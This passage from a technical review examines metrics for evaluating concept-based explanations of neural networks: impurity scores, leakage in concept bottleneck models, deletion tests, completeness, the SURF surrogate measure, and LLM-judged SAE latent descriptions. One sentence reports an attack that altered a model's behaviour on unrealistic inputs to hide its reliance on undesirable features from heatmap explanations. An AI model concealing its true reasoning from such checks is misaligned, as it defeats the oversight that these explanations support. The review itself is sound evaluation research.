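The MIG is also misleading when concepts are correlated. Suppose half the images have stripes, half are red, and the two properties agree in 90% of images. A perfect measure of redness then provides 0.53 bits of information about stripes, because red images are usually striped. This shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.47, so a flawless set of directions gets less than half the maximum score.

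Real concepts are often correlated in this way. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), one of the most popular datasets in the field, contains about 11,800 photographs of 200 species with labels for 112 attributes, many of which are highly correlated. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) therefore ask whether the stripes reading contains more information about redness than the true stripes label does, rather than whether it contains any.

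To find out, they train a small network to predict each concept's label from each learned reading, and measure its success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This gives a table π(ĉ) with a row for each reading and a column for each label. They make a second table, π(c), by predicting the labels from one another. The oracle impurity score for k concepts is

OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ) − π(c)‖

where the double bars mean squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. A score of 0 means that the readings contain exactly as much information about other concepts as the labels do. In the example, the true stripes label predicts redness with an AUC of 0.9. A stripes reading that does equally well adds nothing to the score. If both readings predict the other concept perfectly, each is 0.1 too high, and the score is 0.14.

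Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on 3,000 artificial examples with five concepts. In a pure version, each concept's reading was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In an impure version, the exact position within the same ranges also encoded which of the other four concepts were present, so each reading contained information about all five. Rounding the readings to "present" or "absent" removes the difference between the two versions.

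The oracle impurity score rose from 4.7% to 22.6%, while the MIG was 99.93% for both versions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the MIG missed the difference because of how it estimates mutual information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), for example, sorts each reading into 20 bins. If the bins are 0.05 wide, the hidden code fits inside a single bin, so the MIG can't detect it.

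Some impurities are spread over several readings and cannot be detected from any single one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' other measure, the niche impurity score, therefore excludes the readings that correlate with a concept and tests how well the rest together predict it.

Impurity matters in practice because users of a concept bottleneck model can correct a mispredicted concept and have the model predict the class again. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two models with similar accuracy. Setting randomly chosen concepts to their true values raised the purer model's class accuracy but lowered the less pure model's, presumably because each correction in the less pure model also overwrote information about other concepts. They also found that training with concept labels doesn't guarantee purity, since concept whitening, which uses them, was at least as impure as methods that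 learn without them.

### Is the concept in the picture?

A more basic check of an explanation for a single photograph is whether the concept it names appears in the photograph at all. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested this in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using a post-hoc concept bottleneck model for the CUB bird photographs. Such a model starts from a trained classifier, finds a concept vector for each labelled attribute, and learns to predict the species from the readings along these vectors. A concept's importance for a photograph is its reading multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.

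The most important concept was labelled as present in only 49% of the test photographs, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For example, the most important concept for a photograph of an American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

Part of this may be an artefact of the importance formula, because a negative reading multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of the species. "No white throat" is a good reason to predict a redstart, but the test would count it as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by their readings alone, the top one was present 84% of the time. They correctly object that the readings alone don't determine the prediction, but the difference suggests that the vectors detect concepts better than one would conclude from the 49%.

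The location results are harder to excuse. CUB marks the centre of 12 body parts, so Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the attributes to a part and checked whether the part's centre lay in the most active region of the concept's heatmap. When that region covered a twelfth of the image, it contained the centre 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for a randomly placed region of the same size. When it covered half the image, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% for a random half. In one image, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body.

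Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks and don't claim to measure how useful an explanation is. They also expect a model trained on concept labels for every image to do better.

### Accurate concepts in the wrong place

That expectation holds for predicting whether concepts are present, but less so for locating them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept bottleneck models trained on labels. On CUB, five of them predicted the concept labels with 95–96% accuracy. To test location, the paper computed a heatmap for each concept and measured what share of the heatmap fell inside the labelled region. With a standard heatmap method, this share was 26–40% on CUB and about 6% on Pascal-Part, a dataset of small object parts.

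A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score only a region's share of the image area, so the low figure for small parts is less bad than it looks. The scores also depend heavily on the heatmap method. A different method raised the CUB scores to between 53% and 68%, and the best-scoring model often differed from one method to another.

One test uses edited images instead of heatmaps. Each image shows a bird with one attribute swapped for another, creating a combination the models had not seen in training. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is worse than guessing, and correctly reported the old one as absent in only 50–61%. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise which attributes belong to each species. Such a model recognises the species and then reports that species' usual attributes, whatever the image shows.

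The clearest result comes from PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. All six models predicted these concepts with at least 98% accuracy. A classifier that used the true yes/no labels got about 12% of the classes right. Hard models, which pass only yes/no answers to the classifying part, got 9–10%, while soft models, which can pass on finer values, got 71–75%. The soft models must therefore have passed on a lot of information that the named concepts don't contain, a problem known as leakage.

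This could easily mislead someone who looks only at accuracy. The soft models predict both concepts and classes well, but most of their success on the classes can't come from the concepts that the explanation names. The hard models leaked almost nothing and had purer concepts, but they were much less accurate on PartImageNet. (*CBM-Bench* defines purity as the gap between the best and second-best match for each label, so correlated concepts can lower it, as they do the MIG.)

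For models that discover their own concepts, Alshami and colleagues had no labels to compare with, so they measured how similar the highlighted image regions were. A measure based on short descriptions from a vision-language model rated two SAE-based models among the most polysemantic, while one that groups the regions by visual similarity rated the same two models the least polysemantic. Both measures agreed with human judgments to some extent, the visual one slightly more, but relying on only one could lead a user to the opposite conclusion about which model to choose.

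### The limits of the labels

The labels that this report has so far treated as correct are often wrong. According to Alshami and colleagues, all images of a species in CUB share one list of attributes, so a photograph of a bird with its head turned away still has a label for its beak. A model can get this label right only by inferring it from the rest of the bird. Scoring against such labels therefore rewards the memorising that the edited images exposed and penalises a direction that responds only to visible beaks.

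The choice of dataset can also change the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues applied the method of Bau and colleagues to a scene classifier, once with each of two parts of Broden. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector using one part and a horse detector using the other. It might respond to both, but they found that a label from one part usually scored below the 0.04 cutoff on the other.

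Concept vectors were no more stable when Ramaswamy and colleagues trained them for the same 32 concepts on each part. The vectors separated images with and without the concept well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for each concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. A high score on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a vector is the network's direction for the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but few such datasets exist.

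They also question whether networks could be using the labelled concepts at all. One explanation of the class "bathroom" listed toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". The median score, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the class scores come from a network trained on those classes, while the concept scores come from a simple classifier trained on another network's activations. Still, if a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it probably isn't relying on bathtubs alone.

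More labels would make the vocabulary more complete, but people can't use very many at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people photographs with lists of concepts and asked them to select the concepts present in each photograph and guess which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Concepts listed | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
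| 16 | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |

People who saw only example images for each class guessed correctly 60% of the time and took 12 seconds. When participants could choose explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, and longer ones were more accurate, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. The evidence for this limit is mainly what participants preferred, since guesses were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody was tested on more than 32. The limit is still far below the 1,200 concepts in Broden or the 112 in CUB.

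The list of labels for real photographs will never be complete, whereas in artificial data the experimenter decides which concepts exist. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it detects a concept that Broden lacks. A high IoU is therefore good evidence for a label, at least on that dataset, but a low one may only mean that the dataset has no label for the concept the unit detects. In the gull example, if annotators labelled every part of the bird but not the background, the direction for water would match none of their labels, even though the predictions depend on it.

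## Can the model's own outputs serve as the reference?

Tests of faithfulness use the network's own output as the reference, so gaps in a list of labels don't affect them. In some tests, researchers remove a concept and measure how the output changes. For example, they can show that the gull classifier depends on water by removing the water and checking the gull score, without having to label the water. In other tests, they try to calculate the output from the concepts alone.

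### Removing the evidence patch by patch

Patch-flipping is a common deletion test for heatmaps. Chormai and colleagues divide each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and use the heatmap to rank the squares by relevance. They delete the most relevant squares first and record the class score as they go. If the heatmap marks what the network relies on, the score falls quickly.

The result is the area under the curve of falling scores:

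Area = Σ w(τ) × [f(τ − 1) + f(τ)] / 2

Here f(τ) is the class score after step τ, with negative scores set to zero, and w(τ) is the share of the squares that step τ deletes. A smaller area means a better ranking. Suppose the score starts at 10 and each of three steps deletes a third of the squares. A good ranking might lower the score to 4, then 1, then 0, for an area of 3.3. A poor ranking might lower it to 9, then 6, then 0, for an area of 6.7.

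The same test can grade a single direction in activation space. Chormai and colleagues kept only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, made a heatmap from it, and used the heatmap to rank the squares. In VGG16, the direction that carries the most relevance for the class gave an area of 5.36. The direction that best reconstructs the activations gave 7.92, no better than the single most relevant detector at 7.67. So a direction can capture much of a layer's activity and still explain little of the prediction.

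The heatmap from all the activations scored 5.97, slightly worse than the one from the best single direction. Chormai and colleagues think this is because the full activations also contain evidence against the class, which hides regions that weakly support it.

### Deleting from several heatmaps at once

Chormai and colleagues' method, DRSA, splits a heatmap into several, so its test must handle more than one ranking. They rank the squares separately for each heatmap and, at each step, delete the next squares on every list. If a square appears on two lists, they delete it once.

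The table shows the results for VGG16 with layer-wise relevance propagation, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes. The largest error bar is 0.20.

| How the activations were divided | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Not divided (one heatmap) | 5.97 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 |
| Network Dissection (neurons grouped by their label) | 3.36 |
| DRSA without the class score's response | 3.20 |
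| DRSA | 2.81 |

DRSA has the best score, 2.81 against 5.97 for the single heatmap, but random subspaces already achieve 60% of that drop. Beating the single heatmap is therefore very weak evidence for a method, and the relevant baseline is random subspaces.

The row above DRSA is an ablation, a version of the method with one part removed. It looks for subspaces using only the activations and ignores how strongly the class score responds to them. The difference between 3.20 and 2.81 is the improvement from including that response. Including it brought no improvement on NFNet, a newer and more accurate classifier, where both versions scored 1.96.

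The result for Network Dissection depends on how relevance is calculated. When Chormai and colleagues used Shapley values, which measure a part's contribution by adding it to many different combinations of the other parts, Network Dissection's groups of human-labelled neurons scored 3.30, worse than the 2.96 for random subspaces. This may be partly because they dropped the usual cutoff for a match, so every neuron received a label, however badly it fitted. They used only ten images per class for this test because Shapley values take a long time to compute.

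### Two concepts in the same place

Deleting from several lists at once works best when the lists differ, so the test favours concepts that appear in different parts of the image. Chormai and colleagues intended this. They assume that an image network uses spatially separate patterns, and they describe the test as a check that the heatmaps don't overlap.

A second measure from the same study, separability, makes the consequence easy to calculate:

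Separability = Σₚ maxₖ Rₚₖ − maxₖ Σₚ Rₚₖ

Rₚₖ is the relevance of place p in heatmap k. The first term adds up the highest relevance at each place across the heatmaps. The second is the total relevance of the strongest heatmap.

Suppose a tomato fills two squares, and the network recognises it equally by its colour and its shape. The heatmaps for "red" and "round" are both (3, 3). The first term is 3 + 3 = 6 and the second is also 6, so the separability is 0. If a method instead splits the same evidence into "left half", with heatmap (6, 0), and "right half", with heatmap (0, 6), the total relevance is still 12, but the separability is 12 − 6 = 6. This meaningless split therefore scores well, while the concepts a person would naturally name get the lowest possible score.

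Patch-flipping has the same bias. The lists for "red" and "round" contain the same squares, so each step deletes one square. The lists for "left half" and "right half" contain different squares, so each step deletes two. The test also couldn't show whether colour or shape mattered, because deleting a piece of the tomato removes both. Separating them would take a different edit, such as painting the tomato green.

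DRSA's scores are therefore good evidence for a class like "basketball", where the court, the players and the ball are in different places, but weaker evidence about colours, textures and shapes. Even for spatial separation, the two measures don't always give the same result. On NFNet, patch-flipping produced a tie, but DRSA had a separability of 1.94 and the ablation 1.13.

### Nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept

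Other tests delete whole concepts. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, assign each location in an image to the concept that is most active there. They then delete one concept's region at a time, most relevant first, and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. They plot accuracy against the share of pixels deleted so that methods whose concepts cover large areas don't get an unfair advantage. They also don't look for an immediate collapse in accuracy, because a concept whose deletion causes one may be the whole object.

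One of Kumar and Ahuja's two objections to all such tests is that it is unclear how to remove a concept completely without affecting others. For example, painting grey over the water behind a gull also removes the bird's reflection and adds a large grey shape with sharp edges to the picture.

Working inside the network doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier two-neuron layer, stripes lie along (1, 0) and redness along (0, 1). Suppose a method has also found "red stripes" along (0.71, 0.71). A plain zebra has activations (4, 0), so its reading for red stripes is 2.83. Deleting that concept by subtracting 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) leaves (2, −2), which halves the stripe activation and makes redness negative, even though the zebra was never red.

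The other objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything the network saw in training. In many networks the activations of a layer can't be negative, so no photograph could produce (2, −2). A network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so a large change in its output may not reflect how it treats real images. Kumar and Ahuja point to an attack on heatmap-style explanations that exploited this. The attackers changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features, though it still used those features on realistic inputs.

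Defenders of deletion have tried to make the altered images more realistic. Vielhaben et al. and Chormai et al. both use inpainting, which fills the hole with colours and textures from the surrounding pixels. Both also delete regions from a full image rather than add them one by one to an empty one, because this makes the inpainting easier.

This probably works well for a small object on a plain background, but it works less well for a concept that surrounds the object. If the deleted square and its neighbours are all sea, the inpainting will put the sea back.

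Grobrügge and colleagues use masking instead. They adapt the network's calculations to leave out the deleted region, which is meant to reduce the noise that conventional masking introduces. This requires no invented pixels, but the network still has to classify an irregular cut-out after training on complete rectangular photographs. Neither approach helps with methods that delete from the activations or the weights.

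Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and decline to use them. That seems too strict when the aim is to compare methods. If every method's deleted regions are filled in the same way, much of the distortion affects every method, so DRSA's lead over random subspaces is hard to dismiss as an artefact. Using such a test to claim that a particular explanation is faithful is much riskier.

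Studies are nearly impossible to compare. Kumar and Ahuja list six deletion tests used with five concept discovery methods, and no two are the same. The tests differ in what they delete (pixels, weights or activations), what they replace it with, and what they measure afterwards (accuracy, the class score or the number of classes that fail).

### Can the concepts alone predict the output?

The alternative leaves the input as it is. If an explanation accounts for a prediction, it should be possible to work out the prediction from the explanation. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a score called completeness:

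Completeness = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess)

A_model is the network's accuracy and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. To find A_concepts, Yeh and colleagues keep only an input's readings along the concept vectors and set weak readings to zero. They train a small network to turn these readings back into activations, which they feed into the rest of the original model. If the model is right 90% of the time on ten classes, and 74% of the time with only the concepts, the completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8.

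The score applies to the whole set of concepts, and it can fall sharply if one is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether an odd number of ten yes/no concepts are present, when each is present half the time. Someone who knows only nine of the concepts can't predict the answer better than chance, so nine concepts have a completeness of 0 and all ten have a completeness of 1. A method that scores concepts one at a time could easily overlook all of them.

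Yeh and colleagues point out that a set of concepts may score high on completeness and still look incoherent. They suggest that the model is then relying on something that is hard to explain to people. But some of the score may come from the small network that turns readings back into activations rather than from the concepts, because that network has 500 hidden units and can learn whatever mapping works.

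Vielhaben and colleagues avoid the extra network by working with the last layer, where a class score is just a weighted sum of the activations. (They leave out the constant that each class adds.) The leftover subspace that Grobrügge and colleagues use comes from this work, and it makes the contributions of the concepts and the leftover add up to the class score exactly. This sounds impressive, but it is true for any set of concepts, good or bad, because the leftover absorbs whatever is missing. What matters is its size. If w lists the class's weights and w⊥ is the part of w in the leftover subspace, their completeness score is

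η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

In the earlier three-neuron layer, let the weights for "zebra" be (1, 0.5, 2). The squared length of this vector is 5.25, and its component along the stripes direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 1. With stripes as the only concept, the completeness η is 1²/5.25, or 0.19, but stripes contribute 5 of the 7 points in the zebra photograph's score. The two figures differ so much because η depends only on the weights, not on the activations that real images produce. Neuron 3 has the largest weight, but the zebra photograph hardly activates it.

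Completeness also can't resolve the rotation problem. Any set of directions that spans the whole activation space leaves no remainder, so η is 1 even if the directions are random. A completeness score is therefore not very informative without the number of concepts. In their illustration, Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until η reaches 0.5, and explain a photograph of a police van with five concepts, including blue lights and tyres. The other half of the squared weight for the class isn't assigned to any concept.

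### A surrogate simple enough for a reader

Kumar and Ahuja have a stricter idea of what it means to work out the output from an explanation. They call the procedure for doing this a surrogate, and they think it should be as simple as possible because it stands for the calculation a human reader has to do. If the reader would need a neural network to get from "stripes, hooves, grass" to "zebra", the explanation has left the hard part unexplained. They also want the surrogate to use every part of the explanation, including the importance it assigns to each concept, and to check the scores of all classes, not just the highest-scoring one.

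Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), imitates the network's last layer. That layer multiplies the activations h by a list of weights for each class i and adds a constant bᵢ. The weights have a direction vᵢ and a length αᵢ, so the class score is

yᵢ = αᵢ (h · vᵢ) + bᵢ

This already looks like an explanation with a single concept, where h · vᵢ is how much of the concept is present and αᵢ is how important it is. SURF keeps the form and puts the explanation's own concepts and importances into it:

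ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ rᵢₖ + bᵢ

where rᵢₖ is the reading for the k-th concept of class i. The surrogate has nothing to train. A reader could do the same sum on paper.

For the three-neuron layer, take an explanation of "zebra" with two concepts, stripes with importance 1 and neuron 3 with importance 2, and leave out the constant:

| Image | True class score | Score from the two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 7.0 | 7.0 |
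| Striped shirt | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Brick wall | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Polka-dot dress | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The explanation is exact for the zebra, so it would look perfect to anyone who checked only that photograph. Over all four images, however, the average error is about 0.9. This average error is the first of SURF's two measures, the mean absolute difference between yᵢ and ŷᵢ over all images and classes.

The second converts both sets of scores to probabilities, which is what classifiers usually report, and compares those:

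Probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

averaged over the images. It is the share of the probability that would have to move from one class to another to turn the surrogate's answer into the model's, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. Both rank the first class highest, so a test that compares only the top class would show perfect agreement. But the absolute differences are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.35, which add up to 0.70, and half of that is an error of 0.35. The surrogate ranks the third class a close second, although the model gives it the lowest probability.

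Kumar and Ahuja report both measures because each has a weakness. Raw scores have no fixed scale, so an error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. Averaging the error across classes also gives the winning class no extra weight. Probabilities are easy to interpret but depend mostly on the top class, so a surrogate can get them nearly right while its scores for the other classes are far off.

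### A test for the tests

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja made three artificial ones that can be ranked by faithfulness with certainty. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise 101 kinds of objects. The first explanation takes its concept directions and importances from the network's own final weights. The second keeps the directions but draws the importances at random, and the third draws both at random. A sound measure should give zero error for the first explanation and larger errors for the other two.

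Kumar and Ahuja compared SURF with two older measures. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the original last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure is the completeness test of Yeh and colleagues, which uses a small trained network. The table gives the probability error obtained with each measure, averaged over ten runs.

| Measure | Network's own weights | Random importances | Everything random |
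|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure can't detect random importances because it doesn't use importances. The score would be the same if an explanation listed grass as the main reason for "zebra" and stripes as a trivial one. ConceptSHAP's measure did worse, rating the random explanation as much more faithful than the network's own weights. The surrogate built from random directions picked the model's top class 97.6% of the time. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the small network with a different loss, the measure did badly on all three explanations, so its scores depend on the training as well as on the concepts.

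SURF passes the check partly because its surrogate has the same form as the layer it imitates, so the network's own weights are bound to reproduce the scores. The check is therefore stronger evidence that the two older measures are faulty than that SURF is good.

The first explanation also shows that an explanation can be perfectly faithful without being informative. Its only concept for "zebra" is the network's zebra direction, so it explains the "zebra" prediction only by the fact that the network detected a zebra.

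### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts without labels. They allowed each one five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder shares its latents among all classes, so it received 505 latents in total, of which five could be active at a time. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Probability error | Average score error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
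|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

(CDISCO and CRAFT both factorise the activations, CRAFT in several rounds that break concepts into sub-concepts. The rank correlation compares the order in which the model and the surrogate rank the classes, where 1 means the same order.)

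Five of the seven methods nearly always keep the model's top class, so they score almost equally well on the usual test, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.878. ICE keeps the top class for 98.9% of the images but misplaces nearly two thirds of the probability.

An error of about 0.88 probably means that the surrogate spreads its probability almost evenly over the 101 classes, since several different failures in the previous table gave the same value. By that standard, CRAFT's importances and readings indicate the winning class and almost nothing else.

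Supporters of ICE could object that this is partly a matter of scale. Kumar and Ahuja take ICE's importances from the method that Kim and colleagues used for "striped". That method gives a share of images, between 0 and 1, which nobody designed to be multiplied by a reading. If all of a surrogate's scores are too small by the same factor, the top-scoring class stays the same but the probabilities become too even.

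This objection explains only some of the error. Shrinking every score equally doesn't change the order of the classes, yet ICE's rank correlation is only 0.093, and even the SAE's is only 0.366. A reader who wants to know why the model chose "zebra" over "horse" needs an explanation that is also right about "horse", and none of these explanations can be trusted for that.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most of the methods do badly because they discover the concepts for a class using only images of that class. To calculate probabilities, however, the surrogate must also score, for example, how zebra-like a photograph of a car is, using only concepts fitted to zebras. ConceptSHAP and the SAE avoid this problem by using images from all classes, but ConceptSHAP still does badly.

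The SAE doesn't lead on every network and measure. On the older network VGG11, it still had the lowest probability error, but that error was 0.567, and its surrogate matched the model's top class only 62% of the time, compared with 94% for ICE. On a third image classifier, InceptionV3, the SAE's error was 0.226. On a network that detects attributes in photographs of faces, MCD's surrogate matched the model on 97% of the attributes and the SAE's on 82%.

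The most intuitive result comes from a network that estimates people's ages with an average error of 5.1 years. The ages calculated from the SAE's concepts differ from the network's estimates by 3.7 years, and those calculated from CDISCO's concepts differ by 33 years. CDISCO's explanation of an estimate therefore describes a very different number from the one the network produced.

For SAEs in language models, researchers more often report the reconstruction error, or how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Kumar and Ahuja accept these measures for comparing SAEs. But they argue that the measures alone don't show whether an SAE is faithful enough, because there is no clear way to translate a reconstruction error into errors in the output.

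### How many concepts does a faithful explanation need?

Using more concepts should explain the model more accurately, but people can keep only a few in mind at once. Researchers have mostly chosen the number of concepts by habit, using 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to measure how much each method improves as the number grows.

For four of the seven methods, there is hardly any trade-off, because adding concepts gives readers more to learn with almost no benefit. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improve only slightly, or get worse on at least one of the two measures. The SAE improves at first and then fluctuates. Only MCD and HU-MCD improve steadily, and both level off, so users can reasonably stop adding concepts at that point.

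This experiment also shows that the ranking of methods can depend on the type of test. Grobrügge and colleagues had concluded from a deletion test that their method, HU-MCD, was more faithful than MCD. According to SURF, that is true only when both methods use few concepts, and MCD is more faithful when they use more.

However, the number of concepts makes these two methods look simpler than they are. Each concept is a subspace with several directions, and in Kumar and Ahuja's version every direction has its own importance, taken directly from the network's weights. A reader sees five heatmaps, but the surrogate adds up a longer list of numbers. That sum would be hard to do in one's head, and comparing these methods by number of concepts with methods that have one direction per concept is not entirely fair.

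### Right answers from the wrong concepts

SURF applies only to the last layer, where class scores are weighted sums. At earlier layers, the rest of the network transforms the activations in ways that no simple sum can reproduce, and Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work. This is a serious restriction, because most SAEs for language models are trained on earlier layers. Patch-flipping works at any layer that yields a heatmap. Chormai and colleagues obtained their VGG16 scores from a middle layer.

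SURF also doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. The calculation uses directions, readings and importances but no names or pictures, so swapping the labels "stripes" and "grass" wouldn't change the result. Kumar and Ahuja say researchers should always report it with a separate study of interpretability. The two can easily conflict. MCD has a lower error than most of the methods in the benchmark, but people did worst with MCD out of the three methods in the matching task by Grobrügge and colleagues.

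A more basic weakness of every test that compares outputs on ordinary images is that it can miss a wrong explanation when two concepts usually appear together. In the gull example, the network relies on the water, but an explanation based on yellow beaks could still predict the gull score quite well on similar photographs, because most of them show both. Exposing the error would require photographs of gulls on land, or removing the water from the existing photographs without changing anything else.

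## Can an AI judge stand in for human inspection?

Faithfulness tests don't remove the need for inspection, but for large SAEs researchers now leave most of that work to other AI models.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

In the standard procedure for language models, one model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a latent, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description such as "legal citations". A second model, the judge, is given only that description and a set of new texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. A program checks the predictions against the recorded activations, and the score is the share that are correct.

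EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this procedure, discusses a latent that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test has 50 activating texts, 40 with "don't stop" and ten with "won't stop". The other 50 texts are random, and one of them happens to mention a bus stop. If the judge applies each description literally, the scores are:

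| Description | Activating texts accepted | Random texts accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy if all 50 other texts contain "stop" in other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" | 50 | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 40 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The second description is too broad, but it loses only one point because random texts rarely contain the word. On harder texts it does no better than guessing, and it then scores lower than the narrow description. A score of 99% therefore means little unless we know which other texts the judge saw.

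Testing on equal numbers of activating and other texts also inflates the score of a broad description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for each latent. If one random text in 50 contains "stop", a million texts include about 20,000 with the word, but at most 100 of them activate the latent. The description scores 99% accuracy on the even split, but its predictions would be wrong for at least 199 of every 200 texts that fit it.

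### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of latents

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure in a more demanding form. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, then used only that explanation to estimate how active the neuron would be on each word of other texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

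Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of those neurons as not very interesting. Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe briefly, but GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activate on all and only the texts that refer to the named concept, and whether they have the causal role that the explanation implies. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no such causal role.

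*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* replaced the numerical estimates with yes/no questions. An SAE latent is inactive on nearly every text, so predicting whether it is active already captures most of its behaviour. In detection, the judge reads a short text and decides whether it activates the latent. In fuzzing, some words in the text are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. A difference between the two scores can show what a description is missing. For example, the description "stop" identifies the right word, so it should do well on fuzzing, but it leaves out the context. Detection can reveal this omission if the texts that don't activate the latent are hard enough to tell apart from those that do.

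The yes/no questions are also much cheaper. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 texts per latent, detection costs $588 per 100,000 latents, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest kind of simulation. Detection would cost about $6,000 for a million latents, less than a hundredth of the $720,000 for human ratings.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares the scores with human ratings of how well the descriptions of 81 latents fitted 700 texts. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough to separate clearly bad descriptions from good ones, but not to choose between two similar ones. A measure that needs even less computation, comparing numerical representations of the description and the texts, reached only 0.32. The explainers had improved since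 2023, and descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones.

An explainer shown only the strongest examples writes concise descriptions that fail on weaker activations. Showing it examples from the whole activation range broadens its descriptions but can make them too vague to mean anything. Testing on the top examples alone would miss the failures on weaker activations, so the study tests each description on ten texts from every tenth of the range.

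Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, still call this two-stage procedure standard but show how it can overrate an SAE. They imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of words. If the test texts are a random sample, probably none mentions either. A judge that always answers "inactive" then gets a perfect score regardless of the description.

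Their other objection is that a typical score for a whole SAE is an average that counts every latent equally, although some latents account for far more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang measure a latent's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents had a median combined share of 7.8%, and in some SAEs their share was over 30%. The most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable. If ten such latents in an SAE of 10,000 were incoherent, the share of coherent latents would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, even though those ten might account for nearly a third of the activation on a typical input.

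### Predicting the images that activate a unit

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automates Borowski and colleagues' task for image networks, in which a participant predicts which of two new images activates a unit more. The task doesn't require describing the unit in words. The paper replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look, which its developers fine-tuned to match human judgments.

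Let E⁺ be a set of images that strongly activate the unit and E⁻ a set that activate it least. For a new image q, the method computes

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

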